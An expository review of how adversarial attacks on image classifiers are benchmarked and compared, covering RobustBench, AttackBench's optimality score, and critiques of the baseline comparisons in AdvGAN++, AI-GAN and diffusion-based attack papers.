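RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It covers more than 120 models and offers over 80 of them for download. To keep out defences that merely obstruct gradients, its rules exclude models that behave randomly, have zero gradients, or run an optimisation loop while classifying. Researchers can also submit results from adaptive attacks, which are requested especially when AutoAttack's output suggests that it may have overestimated a model's robustness.

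On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page lists three RobustBench models, led by a 2023 network from Peng and colleagues at 71.1%. The list is out of date, since Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% under AutoAttack in 2024. By comparison, Pintor and colleagues give 44.0% as the best evaluation of the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network from 2017.

Researchers can now show that a new attack is worthwhile by using it to lower the accuracy of models on this list. That is much harder than beating FGSM on an undefended network, because four attacks have already succeeded on the easy images.

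### AttackBench: ranking attacks under one budget

AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, ranks attacks, whereas RobustBench ranks models. It limits each attack to 2,000 passes through the network per image. Forward and backward passes count separately, so this is enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Once an attack reaches the limit, the benchmark returns zero gradients and keeps the best adversarial example found so far.

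The benchmark runs minimum-norm attacks unchanged, except that the team shortened Carlini-Wagner's search to fit. For fixed-budget attacks such as FGSM, it searches for the smallest ε that works on each image. The search has ten trials. It doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success, then uses the remaining trials to narrow the range.

The score, called optimality, compares each attack with an imaginary best attack that takes the smallest distance any method found for each image. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives a curve for each attack, and a stronger attack has a smaller area under it. If ρ is the accuracy on unmodified images and ε₀ the point where the best attack reduces accuracy to zero, then

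optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρ·ε₀ − area for the best attack)

The area is also the average distance at which images fail, counting any distance above ε₀ as ε₀. If ρ and ε₀ are both 1, the best attack averages 0.40 and another averages 0.52, then the second attack scores (1 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.48/0.60, or 80%. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%.

The table gives L2 scores on CIFAR-10 for DDN, FGSM and every Carlini-Wagner implementation in the benchmark. The last column gives the average score across five networks, including two not shown in the table.

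| Attack and library | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network | k-Winners-Take-All | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0% | 96.6% | 83.2% | 92.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, Adversarial Library | 96.0% | 94.4% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, Foolbox | 95.8% | 94.4% | 67.3% | 78.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, CleverHans | 95.5% | 95.5% | 61.2% | 78.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 84.8% | 68.8% | 58.0% | 69.4% |
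| Carlini-Wagner, Torchattacks | 65.3% | 84.4% | 69.3% | 64.8% |
| FGSM (L2 form), Foolbox | 45.5% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 38.2% |

On the undefended network, the three best Carlini-Wagner implementations are within three points of DDN, but the Torchattacks version is about 30 points below them. A paper that used Torchattacks could report a large improvement over Carlini-Wagner that would almost vanish with Foolbox.

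The Torchattacks version fooled the undefended network on every image, but with perturbations much larger than necessary, and fooled the adversarially trained network on only 73% of images. Both results would be expected from its fixed c of 1, which can be too large for an easy network and too small for a hard one. It also used only about 400 of its 2,000 passes on the undefended network. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version loses efficiency because it computes the gradients of the two logits separately, so each step takes two backward passes.

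DDN and APGD share first place for L2 on CIFAR-10, at 92.9%. For L-infinity, the two APGD variants lead with 97.6% and 97.5%, while FGSM (62.9%) and the L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner (62.5%) are among the five weakest attacks. FGSM scores low because its perturbations were much larger than necessary. With a free choice of ε, it still fooled the undefended network on 99.8% of images.

FGSM used only about 60 of the 2,000 passes because it takes a single step. Beating it with 1,000 steps shows only that an attack gets some benefit from the extra steps. FGSM is an informative baseline for other single-step attacks, because one that fools the model on more images at the same ε has found a better direction.

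Brendel and Bethge's attack came last or nearly last for L2, with an average of 30.9%, although it had beaten every rival in its designers' 2019 tests. On the undefended network, the Foolbox version made 634 forward passes and no backward ones, and its success rate was about the same as the network's ordinary error rate. It apparently never found a misclassified image to start from, whereas in the 2019 tests it started from a real image of another class. The low score therefore reflects the default starting procedure more than the method.

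AttackBench uses each library's default settings where possible, so it measures how attacks perform without tuning. This favors DDN and puts attacks that are sensitive to their settings, such as Carlini-Wagner, at a disadvantage. The AttackBench team also includes designers of DDN and FMN, which both rank in the top five for L2, though anyone can rerun the benchmark using its public code.

### AdvGAN++

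Baseline comparisons in papers on new generators have been less careful. In *AdvGAN++*, Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019) replaced the generator's image input with random noise and the features that the target network's last convolutional layer computes from the image. The generator outputs a complete new image instead of a perturbation. The idea is that these features are easier to disturb than pixels.

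One consequence is that, unlike with AdvGAN, the attacker needs most of the target network for every new image, to compute the features.

Mangla and colleagues did not retrain AdvGAN. Their AdvGAN figures match those in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, but with the results for the ensemble and iterative defences swapped. The table lists the published AdvGAN success rates under the correct defences.

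| Network and defence | AdvGAN, as copied | AdvGAN, as published | AdvGAN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ensemble training | 12.6% | 13.5% | 28.0% |
| MNIST, iterative training | 13.5% | 12.6% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, ensemble training | 29.5% | 14.3% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, iterative training | 14.3% | 29.5% | 32.3% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet, ensemble training | 20.8% | 13.9% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet, iterative training | 13.9% | 20.8% | 43.2% |

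If the AdvGAN++ results are labelled correctly, the new attack still has the higher rate in every row, but the margins change a lot. Its lead on the ResNet with iterative training falls from 18 percentage points to 3.

The tests also differ in ways that favour AdvGAN++. Its attack was untargeted, so any wrong answer counted, while AdvGAN aimed at a chosen class. AdvGAN also kept its perturbations within fixed limits. AdvGAN++ penalises L2 distance during training, but its paper states no limit for the tests, so its perturbations may have been larger.

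The MNIST target network also differed. Mangla and colleagues attacked design C from the paper on ensemble adversarial training, while AdvGAN's network C uses Carlini and Wagner's design. For the undefended test, they copied the 97.9% that AdvGAN achieved on its network A. AdvGAN achieved 98.3% on its network C, almost equal to AdvGAN++'s 98.4%.

### AI-GAN

The comparison by Bai and colleagues is closer, because their generator, AI-GAN, is targeted like AdvGAN and keeps to the same limits. It takes the target class as a second input. During training, the discriminator also learns to classify attacked images correctly, including examples from a separate attack algorithm. The generator has to fool this second classifier as well as the target network.

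For undefended networks, Bai and colleagues copied AdvGAN's success rates. On MNIST, AI-GAN averaged 99.1% and 98.5% on two networks, against 97.9% and 98.3% for AdvGAN. These leads are too small to mean much without repeated runs, but AI-GAN matches AdvGAN with one generator instead of ten specialised ones, which is a practical gain. AI-GAN also averaged 87.8% on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, for which the paper gives no AdvGAN result.

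For defended networks, the AI-GAN researchers also copied AdvGAN's MNIST figures, but they apparently reran AdvGAN on CIFAR-10, since their figures there differ from the published ones. They write that AI-GAN has the highest success rates and outperforms nearly all other approaches. It had the highest rate in 7 of 12 cases, PGD and AdvGAN in two each, and Carlini-Wagner in one. On CIFAR-10, AI-GAN's rates ranged from 9.6% to 12.5%, and most of them, like AdvGAN's, are suspiciously close to 10%.

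Neither paper reports how long its generator or AdvGAN trained. An equal comparison would give both generators the same training images, training time, access to the target and perturbation limit. Without these, a higher success rate may come from longer training or a better-tuned loss rather than from the new design.

### Generators for transfer, and attacks with no limit

Some later generators are designed to fool networks they weren't trained against. In 2019, Naseer and colleagues trained generators on paintings, cartoons or medical scans and used them to attack ImageNet classifiers. Their loss pushes the classifier's outputs for the original and altered images apart, whatever the images show. They reported success rates of up to about 99% with pixel changes of at most 10 on the 0–255 scale. AdvGAN's ImageNet test had a limit of 0.01 on a 0–1 scale, about a quarter as large, and required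 the classifier to output a chosen class, so the two results don't show which generator is better.

Other generators drop the perturbation limit. *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (2018) compares such an attack with entries to the MNIST challenge, which all had to stay within 0.3. It reports that its attack had the highest success rate, but concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair. *AT-GAN* (2019) also sets no limit and compares its attack with PGD and others. It reports that its attack had the highest success rate against every defended MNIST model it tested.

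Without a limit on the size of the change, an attack can reach a high success rate trivially. A generator asked for a 3 that the classifier labels as an 8 can draw something close to a real 8, which the classifier labels correctly. People therefore have to check what the image shows. A win over PGD at ε = 0.3 shows that adversarial training against small changes does not protect against larger ones, but it is little evidence of which attack is stronger.

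Attackers can also use diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, as generators. AdvDiff, by Dai and colleagues (2023), steers each denoising step towards misclassification. It creates a new image, so there is no original to measure a distance from. Diff-PGD, by Xue and colleagues (2023), starts from a real photograph. It adds some noise, uses a diffusion model to remove it, classifies the result and uses the loss gradient for a PGD step. This process keeps the image realistic.

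Counting only passes through the classifier would understate Diff-PGD's computation, because each step also runs the diffusion model several times. AdvGAN, by contrast, needs a long training run but then only one quick pass per image. A fair comparison of the two would report total computing time for a stated number of images, including any training.

### Has anyone reproduced AdvGAN?

The independent evidence is limited and mixed. On undefended MNIST networks, one public re-implementation roughly matched the published success rates at ε = 0.3, but Karantonis's was far weaker.

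For defended networks, the AdvGAN++ paper only repeats the published figures. Bai and colleagues appear to have re-run AdvGAN, and they report 9.3% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet with iterative training. The original paper reports 29.5%, but the defended networks may differ.
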